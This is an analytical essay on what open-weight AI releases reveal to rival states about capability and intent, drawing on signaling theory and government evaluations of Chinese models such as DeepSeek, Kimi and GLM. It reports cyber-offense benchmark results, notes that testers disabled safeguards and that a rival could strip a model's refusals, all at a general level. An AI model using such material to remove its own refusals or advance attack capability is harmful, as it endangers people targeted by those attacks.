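# Open AI model releases as signals of capability and intent between rival states

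## Open-weight releases and the basic theory of signals

An open-weight release publishes an AI model's trained parameters, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model. Companies make such releases for commercial and scientific reasons, but foreign governments watch them too, because a rival state can learn something about what the developer's country is able to build. It is less clear whether the rival can also learn something about what that country wants. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the question prominent in January 2025 when it published R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The release shocked investors, and the chip maker Nvidia suffered the biggest one-day loss of any company in US stock-market history, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) recounts.

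### What a developer publishes

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as open-weight when the developer supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model processes), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model. The training data and training code usually stay private, so specialists prefer "open-weight" to the more common "open source". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, uses the same definition, so the two sides at least agree on what counts as an open-weight release.

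Most people use AI models through an app or an API (application programming interface), while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Michaelov and colleagues describe problems that this kind of access causes for scientists, and the same problems would trouble an intelligence analyst just as much. The developer can change the model without notice. Between March and June 2023, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by up to 60 percent. The output also comes from a whole system, which may include hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator, so an outsider cannot tell how much of a good answer to credit to the model. Finally, a chat interface shows only the finished text, not the probabilities that the model assigned to the alternatives.

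Interface access is still worth something as evidence. Michaelov and colleagues accept that a closed model is good enough for an existence proof: if a system solves a problem whose solution anyone can check, then some system can solve it. A rival government that wants to know whether the model itself did the work, and whether the same model will do it again next month, is much better off with the weights. Once its staff have downloaded a copy, they have a fixed object. They can test it on their own machines for as long as they like, with questions that the developer never sees. (Hardware and software settings still affect the results, so two laboratories may get slightly different answers.)

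A developer cannot undo an open-weight release. With a closed model, a company can revoke access, change the filters, watch for suspicious use or shut the system down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the loss of control over access and monitoring among the distinctive properties of downloadable weights. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model from their pages, which deters casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can run it or post it elsewhere. Tse and colleagues call releases "one-directional" because a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them afterward. So if a release alarms a rival government, the developer cannot calm things down by taking it back. The rival also gets the model itself, whereas watching a missile on parade gives it only information.

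### Rivals with reasons to mislead

States rarely know each other's strength and plans as well as they know their own, a condition game theorists call incomplete information. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), made this condition central to the study of conflict. Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, given that war is costly and both sides would be better off settling on its expected terms. One of his two main answers is that each side has private information about its capability and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it.

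In principle, two rival states could share what they know about their strength, agree on the likely outcome of a war, and settle accordingly. But each also wants the settlement to favour itself. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter a challenge or win concessions, or hide it because disclosure would help the enemy prepare. In 1904, just before the Russo-Japanese War, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once.

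States competing over AI may have reason to overstate their capabilities or to understate them. China's government might want Washington to think that US export controls (legal limits on sending goods such as AI chips abroad) have failed, so that Washington drops them. It could instead want Washington to believe that Chinese laboratories are far behind and so see no need to tighten the controls. An American government that hoped to discourage a race would have reason to overstate its lead.

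States can also misrepresent their aims in either direction. Yoder (2026) distinguishes two situations in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. In coercive bargaining, states dispute something they both want, so each has reason to look more determined than it is. In reassurance, a state tries to convince a rival that it will not use an advantage against it, so a hostile state has reason to look friendlier than it is. Two states can be in both situations at once. Yoder's example is the United States and China, which bargain over Taiwan while Washington remains unsure whether China will uphold or challenge the rules of the world economy. A government interpreting a foreign release therefore needs some view of whether the other state would exaggerate its determination or its friendliness.

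### When an act is informative

Signaling theory reduces the situation to a sender and a receiver. The sender has a hidden characteristic, called its type, that the receiver wants to know, such as how good the sender's best model is or whether it means to use AI to coerce its neighbours. The receiver starts with an estimate of the sender's type and revises it after seeing what the sender does.

Cheap talk is a message that the sender loses nothing by sending, whether it is true or false, and it should not change the receiver's estimate. Suppose a state could get a better deal by announcing that it would fight. It would make the announcement whether or not it meant to fight, so the other side would learn nothing from it. Fearon gives an example from July 1914. The Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia, but the German secretary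 of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier, and the warning had little effect in Berlin. Fearon allows that talk can matter in some negotiations, for example as a sign that a party is ready to bargain seriously, and between states that deal with each other often enough to build a reputation.

A costly signal is an act that conveys information because senders of one type find it worth the cost and senders of another type do not. Not every expensive act is credible. Yoder specifies that the cost must fall on the dishonest sender, who wants to pass for another type, while an honest sender may bear little or no cost.

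In an example with invented numbers, a government thinks a foreign laboratory is equally likely to be strong, with a much better unreleased model, or weak, with nothing better than the model it now sells. Being thought strong is worth 10 units to the laboratory, in investment and prestige, and being thought weak is worth nothing. Giving away the current model costs a strong laboratory 1 unit, since its customers will soon pay for the better one, but costs a weak laboratory 15 units, since it has nothing else to sell. A strong laboratory therefore gains 9 units by publishing its model, while a weak one would lose 5 and so keeps its model closed. The government can tell which type it faces by whether the laboratory publishes, a result game theorists call separation.

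Suppose a state subsidy now cuts the weak laboratory's cost from 15 units to 3. Both types then publish, an outcome called pooling. A fifty-fifty reputation is worth 5 units, which covers either type's cost, and a laboratory that held back would be taken for weak. The release looks as generous as before, but the government learns nothing about the reserve from it and is left with the even odds it began with.

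Most real cases lie somewhere between. If strong laboratories publish 90 percent of the time and weak ones 30 percent, a government that began at even odds and then sees a release should be 75 percent confident that the laboratory is strong:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

How much the estimate moves depends on the ratio between the two rates, here three to one. The cost of the release and the attention it attracts matter only to the extent that they affect that ratio. This standard is hard to apply because the receiver has to judge what the other type of sender would have done, which nobody observes directly.

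*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the idea of costly signals to AI. It distinguishes four kinds of cost a signal can carry, including those of public pledges that are awkward to break and of money spent at the outset. It also warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may weigh costs differently from governments. Both warnings apply to open releases, where the sender is usually a firm concerned with its customers and investors.

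Hard evidence is something the receiver can check directly, so believing it does not depend on trusting the sender or on how costly the signal was. If a government downloads a model and the model solves a hundred unpublished problems in the government's own laboratory, the government knows the model can solve such problems, whatever the developer's motives. The test does not show how the developer made the model, how much money and how many chips that took, or what else the developer has.

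### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis had earlier drawn a related distinction between signals and indices in his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. As Snyder summarizes it in *Robert Jervis* (2000), signals are indications of intent that an actor can issue "on the cheap", while indices are too costly to fake or too much a part of the actor. Snyder treats the pair as forerunners of cheap talk and costly signals, and most later writers use "signal" for both. Jervis's vocabulary is still useful for describing evidence that a sender gives off without meaning to communicate anything.

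In an open release, the developer's own account of its training budget is a signal in Jervis's narrow sense. The model's behaviour on a test that the rival wrote and kept secret is much closer to an index. Scores on public benchmarks fall between the two, because a developer can train its model on the questions and inflate its scores. Jervis examined how actors manipulate indices as well as signals.

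An index also works only for a receiver with a theory that connects it to the hidden characteristic. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) gives the example of social unrest. An official who believes that governments start foreign conflicts to distract from trouble at home will take unrest in a rival state as a warning of aggression, while a colleague who rejects that theory will not. Two analysts can disagree about a Chinese release in the same way if one thinks Chinese companies publish what the party wants published and the other thinks they publish whatever wins them users.

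### Capability and intent

People who call a release "a signal" often conflate capability, meaning what the developer and perhaps its country can build, with intent, meaning what the government behind it plans to do with that ability. Testing can establish much of the capability but very little of the intent, since the weights are the same whether the publisher is generous, short of customers or trying to displace American suppliers. Evidence of capability may even make the question of intent more pressing, because a stronger model is more worrying in the hands of a hostile state.

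Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, regards the second question as the more urgent gap. His *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* argues that without credible signs of harmless aims, companies and militaries will cut more corners on safety for fear that others will outcompete them. He also thinks such signs are hard to give. One difficulty is that intentions can change. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a race for superhuman AI and gives most weight to his other explanation for war, that states cannot bind themselves to a bargain. A state that is sincere today may still exploit a decisive lead once it has one, so a rival would have reason to worry even if it knew everything about that state's current models and intentions.

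### Four readings of a release

A rival government can interpret an open-weight release in at least four ways. It can take the release as proof that the developer has a model at least this capable, though the release doesn't show whether the developer has a better one.

The government can instead take the release as a costly and therefore credible signal. On this reading, the developer has given away something it could have sold, which only a certain type of developer would do, perhaps one that is confident about its next model or sincerely committed to sharing. This reading depends on the ratio in the example above, and therefore on whether other types would have published too.

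A more suspicious official might see the release as a capability demonstration, a public showing of an ability that is meant to change what others believe or do. On this view, the sender gives up little by releasing the model and times the release for political effect, for instance just before a summit or a decision on export controls, so observers would learn more from the date than from the weights.

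The remaining possibility is partial disclosure, in which the developer publishes one model and holds back a stronger one, called a reserve model. This is ordinary business when the company sells access to the stronger model as a closed service. OpenAI, for example, published two open-weight models in August 2025, its first since 2019, and continued to offer its leading models only as closed services. A rival government would worry about a reserve model that nobody outside the company has seen, especially if the published model leads outsiders to underestimate the company's capabilities.

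A single release can fit several of these descriptions at once. A well-timed demonstration still proves a minimum capability. A laboratory's decision to give away its current model can also be read as both a costly signal and a partial disclosure, because a laboratory with something better in reserve loses the least by doing so.

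## What published weights prove about capability

A rival can test downloaded weights for itself, so the safest inference from an open-weight release is that the developer's country can field a model at least that capable. This inference is narrow, because the test doesn't show how much more capable the country's best models might be. Much of the excitement over DeepSeek in January 2025 was about how cheaply the company had trained its models and on which chips, and a rival can't settle either question by examining the weights.

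Once the weights are public, every country with the hardware can deploy the model, including the rival that is testing it. The developer's country differs in having produced the model, and how much credit that deserves depends partly on how much the developer copied from others.

### Testing a downloaded model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US government's main tester of foreign models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from the hosting site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not use Z.ai's API or any other company's, so Z.ai had no chance to interfere with the test. CAISI warns that tests through those APIs might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

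A tester who sets up another developer's model incorrectly may wrongly attribute the poor results to the model. CAISI guards against this by first reproducing scores that the developer has published. With GLM-5.2, it matched Z.ai's results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on the 2026 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition. CAISI used a compressed version that stores the weights at lower precision, apparently the one Z.ai offers its own customers, so the matching scores also showed that compression had done no serious harm.

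A rival with the weights can also train the model further on its own material (fine-tuning) or stop it from refusing dangerous requests. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals in place and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. An intelligence service that wanted to know what the model could do for an attacker would remove the refusals first.

Other governments can run the same checks, so a state that distrusts both Beijing and Washington can still find out for itself how good a published model is. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October 2026. The institute found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at developing attack code. Z.ai had claimed an improvement of about that size in August,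 when it reported a score of 54.4 percent on the ExploitBench test, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026).

### What the official tests found

CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and it solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cyber tasks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the result with the words "American AI dominates". The DeepSeek weights and many of the benchmarks are public, so a biased evaluator would run a real risk of being caught. That is some reason to trust the findings, even though CAISI belongs to a government with an obvious interest in them.

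Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. K2 Thinking scored 93.1 percent on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, slightly above the 91.8 percent of OpenAI's GPT-5, but only 40.0 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where GPT-5 scored 73.5. CAISI also concluded that a growing number of Chinese companies could build models at the domestic frontier. Looking across several companies seems to be the right way to judge a state's capability. One strong release might reflect an exceptional team or a lucky training run, but strong releases from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai within a year are much harder to explain that way.

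CAISI's April 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how far a developer's account can differ from a rival state's measurement. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put the lag at about eight months. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, and included two that DeepSeek could not easily have trained for. One was PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which the model rewrites a software tool in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44 percent on it, against 60 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 78 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the public GPQA-Diamond benchmark, V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 were only a point apart.

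To reduce many benchmarks to one number, CAISI borrows a method from the scoring of exams, called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task depends only on the gap between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to the whole table of results and rescales them so that each 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap that multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. The method assumes that a single ability explains success on every task, which makes it easy to draw a trend line but hides the kind of unevenness that K2 Thinking showed.

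*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyber skills. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, and ran the models through simulated attacks on whole computer networks. It then looked for the earlier closed model that came closest to matching each open model's performance. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 from February. On the network attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI concluded that the best open models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

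CAISI's tests also placed GLM-5.2's cyber skills level with Opus 4.6, so two institutes using largely different tests reached the same conclusion. That agreement is better evidence than either lag figure alone. Both figures compare published Chinese models with American models already on sale, so they leave out any stronger models that either side has not released.

The best-known official test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, came before anyone outside the company could download the model. Moonshot opened K3 to users on 16 July 2026, the institutes published their preliminary assessment on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), and the weights appeared on 27 July (Cross, 2026, *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index*). Because of how K3 was hosted, the institutes ran only a selection of their tests. They estimated its overall cyber ability from a single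 benchmark, with a wider margin of error than for other models.

That benchmark, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and measures how far the model progresses from crashing the program toward arbitrary code execution, which means full control of the target. The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an average of 76.2 percent for the American models on ExploitBench.

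| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full control, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

A government could probably have treated a test of the hosted K3 as seriously, or nearly as seriously, as a test of downloaded weights, because Moonshot had promised to release the weights the following week. If Moonshot had been serving a better model than the one it meant to publish, anyone could have found the difference by running the same questions on the weights. The promise would have been less reassuring if the release date had been vague. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot again announced a model before releasing its weights in October, when it unveiled K3.1 Pro and set 4 November as the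 date for the weights. Governments may often have to form a first opinion before they can download a model.

### Why a test can understate a model

A success on a fair test proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the tester didn't find the right way to ask. K3 finished the whole simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", in one of ten attempts. Its average of 17 steps helps measure its reliability, but the one success is stronger evidence about what K3 can do than the nine failures are. An attacker can also keep trying. If each run had an independent 10 percent chance of success, 22 runs would give about a 90 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90). Ten attempts are too few to estimate that 10 percent reliably, and the simulation has no defenders who would notice earlier attempts. Still, AISI estimated that a full run with GLM-5.2 costs about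 $46, so the cost of repeated runs would hardly deter a state.

Small choices by the tester also change the scores. When CAISI dropped a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2's results fell by 5 to 10 percent. CAISI's July report gives GLM-5.2 an ExploitBench score of 21.4 percent, with a standard error of 0.9, while the joint assessment two weeks later gives 24 percent. AISI says that it made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance and so probably underestimates them slightly. When a model stalls halfway through a network attack, AISI cannot tell whether the model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or loses track of a long plan. Better software around the model might fix the second problem without changing the weights.

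Tests of a published model understate capability most because they miss what further training can add. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), but it more than doubled its predecessor's ExploitBench score in two months. The tests of GLM-5.2 were accurate, but they were a poor guide to what Z.ai, or a foreign government with a copy, could build from it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model twelve days earlier. An official who concluded from the K3 results in July that Chinese open models were safely behind in cyber would have been out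 of date by the end of August.

Tests can overstate a model's ability too, if the developer has trained it on the benchmark questions or very similar material. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects in his newsletter *Import AI 465* that Moonshot tuned K3 to the popular benchmarks and that this somewhat weakened its general ability. This is a reason to rely on unpublished tests such as PortBench, and to state the floor in terms of particular tasks. For example, V4 Pro's score on GPQA-Diamond proves that it can answer those questions, but not that it is as useful as every other model with the same score.

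### The $5.6 million claim

Nothing in a file of weights records what the developer paid to produce it. The best-known cost claim in the field comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the base model from which it made R1. DeepSeek wrote that it had trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). It assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

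2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

The arithmetic is consistent with the rest of the account, since 2,048 chips would need about 57 days to supply that many hours. But people misread the figure, which covers the training of V3 and not the further training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek said it also excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure is a notional rental cost, so it leaves out the cost of buying chips and building data centres. Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, found no substantive evidence against the claim, but he thinks the company chose a way of reporting that made it look as economical as possible. He rightly calls it unfair to compare the figure with American companies' total infrastructure spending, which covers much more than one training run.

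Outside estimates of DeepSeek's chip fleet are far larger. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* gives the breakdown as at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, along with 10,000 older A100s. Mok also gives a total of 50,000 but says they are all H800s. These estimates don't deserve much confidence, since the sources disagree about which chips make up the total and nobody outside the company has counted them. They are still compatible with DeepSeek's own figure, because a company with 50,000 chips could use 4 percent of them for a two-month training run and report the cost of that run accurately.

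The $1.63 billion is almost 300 times the $5.6 million. A government estimating what it would take to build a company like DeepSeek should start from the larger number, but allow for the same servers also running the models for customers. If it already has the staff, methods and data, and only wants to know how much computing one more model of V3's quality would need, it can start from the smaller number.

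Published weights help a little in judging the smaller claim. The computing needed to train a model grows roughly with the number of parameters in use multiplied by the amount of text. Anyone can count the parameters in the file, but outsiders have only the developer's word for the amount of text and the number of failed runs. CSIS adds that V3's efficiency was in line with existing trends, citing an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that better algorithms and architectures improve performance about threefold a year at a given level of computing. A cheap and capable model from somewhere was therefore to be expected, but people in the field were surprised that it came from China.

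### Which chips, and whether they were legal

DeepSeek's statement that it used H800s matters more to Washington than the price. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market as a version of its H100 that complied with the American export limits of October 2022. The US government restricted the H800 as well a year later, and it has never allowed the sale of H100s to China. As CSIS points out, DeepSeek would have had good reason to hide any training on H100s, because disclosing it would mean admitting to evading export controls. It would name the H800 whether it had used only H800s or smuggled H100s, so its statement alone is very weak evidence of which chips it used.

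The model's design is better evidence. The H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the H100. The analyst Ben Thompson noticed that many of DeepSeek's engineering choices make most sense as ways to work around that weakness. A team with plenty of H100s would have had little reason to make them. In Jervis's terms this is closer to an index than a signal, since DeepSeek probably didn't redesign its whole training system to support a cover story. CSIS infers that DeepSeek has many H800s and that a company can train a model like V3 on them alone. It does not infer that DeepSeek has no other chips, and it mentions Chinese press reports that R1 was trained on H100s.

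The same dispute has recurred over Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are covered by American export controls. K3's published weights cannot confirm or refute the allegation, because a model trained on one kind of chip can run on another and carries no reliable trace of the chips used to train it. Settling the question requires shipping records, satellite images of data centres or an informant.

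R1's weights are compatible with DeepSeek having used either legally sold or smuggled chips, and what the release shows about export controls depends on which it used. Many commentators took the release as proof that the controls had failed. If DeepSeek's account is true, the company trained V3 on powerful chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China for about a year. The model is then evidence that the first version of the controls was badly drawn, but weak evidence about the stricter version that followed. If the account is false, the problem is smuggling, and the remedy would be enforcement.

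### Copying and leading

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which passes on some of the stronger model's ability at lower cost. It does not change the minimum capability that published weights prove, since a model that can break into a network can do so however it was trained. But it matters for forecasts, because a laboratory that depends on distillation needs others to build stronger models first. Its next model may be only as good as the models it can access, and it might fall behind if American companies cut off that access.

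Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to improve K3. The Decoder suggests that the cyber results fit the accusation. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking, so Claude outputs collected through the public interface would include a lot of general knowledge and programming but few exploits. A model trained on them might match American models on ordinary benchmarks but do much worse on ExploitBench, as K3 did.

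This hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin, because uneven profiles are too common among models of all kinds to identify a copy. The same pattern would appear if Moonshot had built K3 independently without training it in hacking, or if Clark is right about tuning to popular benchmarks. Moonshot's K2 Thinking was already strong in mathematics and weak in hacking exercises in November 2025. A few weeks after K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent, so at least one Chinese company found a way to teach a model these skills. It is unknown whether Z.ai did so without help from American models.

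An example with invented numbers shows why a strong release tells a rival so little on this question. Suppose a government thinks a foreign laboratory is equally likely to be an innovator or a copier. An innovator would produce a model this strong 80 percent of the time and a copier 60 percent of the time. After the release, the government should put the chance of an innovator at 57 percent:

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.57

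Suppose the laboratory also publishes a new training method, and outsiders confirm that it works. If 40 percent of innovators but only 5 percent of copiers would manage this, the estimated probability that the laboratory is an innovator rises to about 91 percent. The method is much stronger evidence of the laboratory's type than the model's strength is.

DeepSeek has provided this better kind of evidence. When some commentators dismissed R1 as propaganda, researchers at American universities reproduced some of the results in the V3 and R1 papers, and American companies began adapting the techniques to their own models. CSIS judges that US firms had already discovered some of these techniques and kept them quiet, while others were new. It also notes that DeepSeek's technical team seems to have studied almost entirely in China. This doesn't rule out distillation, since a company can invent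 one part of its method and copy another, but it makes it hard to maintain that DeepSeek could only follow others. Replication also has a limit. A team working from a published method skips the failed experiments behind it, so it can confirm that the method is efficient but not how much was spent discovering it.

The published tests of Moonshot's and Z.ai's models show what the models can do, but they show much less about whether either company could have built them if Claude and GPT had not existed.

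### Serving a model to many users

A country that wants to use AI across its economy, or to run thousands of hacking agents at once, needs both a model's weights and enough chips to run it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launching K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot was preparing to sell shares and had reason not to turn customers away, so the pause is fairly good evidence of a real shortage. A release can make a country's computing capacity look greater than it is, because once other companies host the model on their own machines, it may have many millions of users without the developer's country supplying any of the computing.

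Developers can also publish the software that runs their models. On 20 October 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models for customers, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On 1 December it added the version it uses to run V4.1 Flash in live service on Huawei's Ascend chips. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), in the state-owned *Global Times*, reports that DeepSeek presented this as proof in real operations that Chinese chips can serve AI to the highest standard.

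Along with the code, DeepSeek published a comparison between Ascend and a rival chip that it did not name. HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026) gives the figures:

| Per card, in live service | Huawei Ascend | Unnamed rival |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput when reading input | 26,030 | 77,740 |
| Throughput when writing output | 7,409 | 17,840 |
| Typical wait for the first word | 277 ms | 205 ms |
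| Revenue per hour, off-peak prices | 118 yuan | 318 yuan |

Users would hardly notice the difference in waiting time, but an Ascend card earns its owner a little over a third as much as an Nvidia card. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in November that Huawei's technology was about two years behind. A company that only wanted to advertise China's independence from Nvidia would probably have left out the comparison, which makes the figures somewhat easier to believe. But they come from a snapshot of only two hours, according to Faisal's *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (2026).

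With the code, the model's weights and some Ascend 950 cards, a foreign government's engineers could measure how fast the chips run the model. Before the release, they would have had to write and tune that code themselves, and a poor result might have been due to their software rather than the chips. Now anyone who can get the cards can test part of the hardware claim, though DeepSeek's live system runs on groups of 128 cards.

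In *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？*, 崔 (2026) interviewed Zhong Xinlong of the Chinese research institute CCID, who said that DeepSeek had not fully published several components of its service, including the system that balances work between machines and the distributed cache, which stores earlier calculations for reuse. The headline numbers depend heavily on the cache. The average request contained about 98,400 tokens (word fragments), and 97.2 percent of the input was already in the cache, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 uncached tokens before answering. An outsider without that cache, or with customers whose requests repeat less, should expect a longer wait. The published code also doesn't show how many Ascend cards DeepSeek operates or what share of its traffic they carry.

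It also does not cover training, which is harder for Chinese chips and is the main target of American export controls. But Zhong expects that as domestic chips take on more of the work of serving customers, companies will be able to use their best chips to train the next models. If he is right, an analyst should raise the estimate of China's training capacity somewhat because of the Huawei code, even if every Chinese frontier model is still trained on Nvidia hardware.

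## Whether giving a model away is a costly signal

Tests of a published model cannot show whether its developer has something better, but the decision to publish might. Giving away a model that could have been sold proves a company's strength only if a weaker company would have kept its model to itself.

### Spence's condition

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when a costly act is informative. In his model, an employer cannot see how productive applicants are before hiring them, but can see how much education they have. Spence assumed that education does not affect productivity. The employer can still learn about applicants' productivity from their education, provided that more productive applicants can get it at lower cost. If the cost is the same for everyone, they all make the same choice, and the employer cannot tell them apart.

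In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. A level of education y costs the less productive y and the more productive y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a certain level, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers stay away if 1 > 2 − y*, and more productive workers get the education if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when

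1 < y* < 2

Everyone gets the education if the employer asks for 0.8, and nobody does if the employer asks for 2.5. A signal can therefore be too costly as well as not costly enough, and the employer learns nothing from high cost alone.

Spence adds that an applicant may get an education because it is worth the cost, without thinking of it as a signal, and the employer will still draw a conclusion from it. Likewise, a company may publish a model purely to win customers, but a government shouldn't ignore the release just because nobody meant it as a message. Spence also notes that the cost of an act can depend on one ability and not another. The cost of a release might depend on what else the developer has built, how many chips it owns, or something a foreign government doesn't care about.

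Spence's job applicants enter the market rarely and have no reputation to protect. AI companies release models every few months, and everyone can see what they release next. A rival government can therefore check its past inferences, much as the employers in his model learn how productive people are after hiring them.

### Four ways to pay for a signal

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a message costly. They can sink costs by paying at the outset for something like mobilizing troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that will embarrass them if they abandon it. In his model, leaders never bluff with either, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledges that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to work in every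 real case.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two types differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the sender's later conduct changes it. Separating these differences gives two more mechanisms. Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's territory, come later whatever the sender does. The sender incurs reducible costs immediately but recovers some of them by following through. A government that builds bomb shelters, for example, benefits from them only if there is a war. CSET uses the same four mechanisms in its report on AI.

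| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Nearest equivalent in an open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Competitors can study the model from the first day |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Customers run the model themselves or buy it from other hosts |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking its word | Embarrassment if a company promises weights and then withholds them |
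| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender recovers some by following through | Free users who may later pay for a better model |

The cost of training a model does not make its release a costly signal, so it does not belong in this table. A company has already spent that money by the time it decides whether to publish, and companies that keep their weights private have spent it too.

Lost sales are mostly an installment cost, meaning one the developer pays over time. Quek warns that a sender may stop paying installments, which weakens the signal, unless something commits it irrevocably. A release commits the developer because nobody can recall the weights. This makes the cost certain, but Spence's condition requires the cost to differ between strong and weak developers, and the commitment doesn't create that difference.

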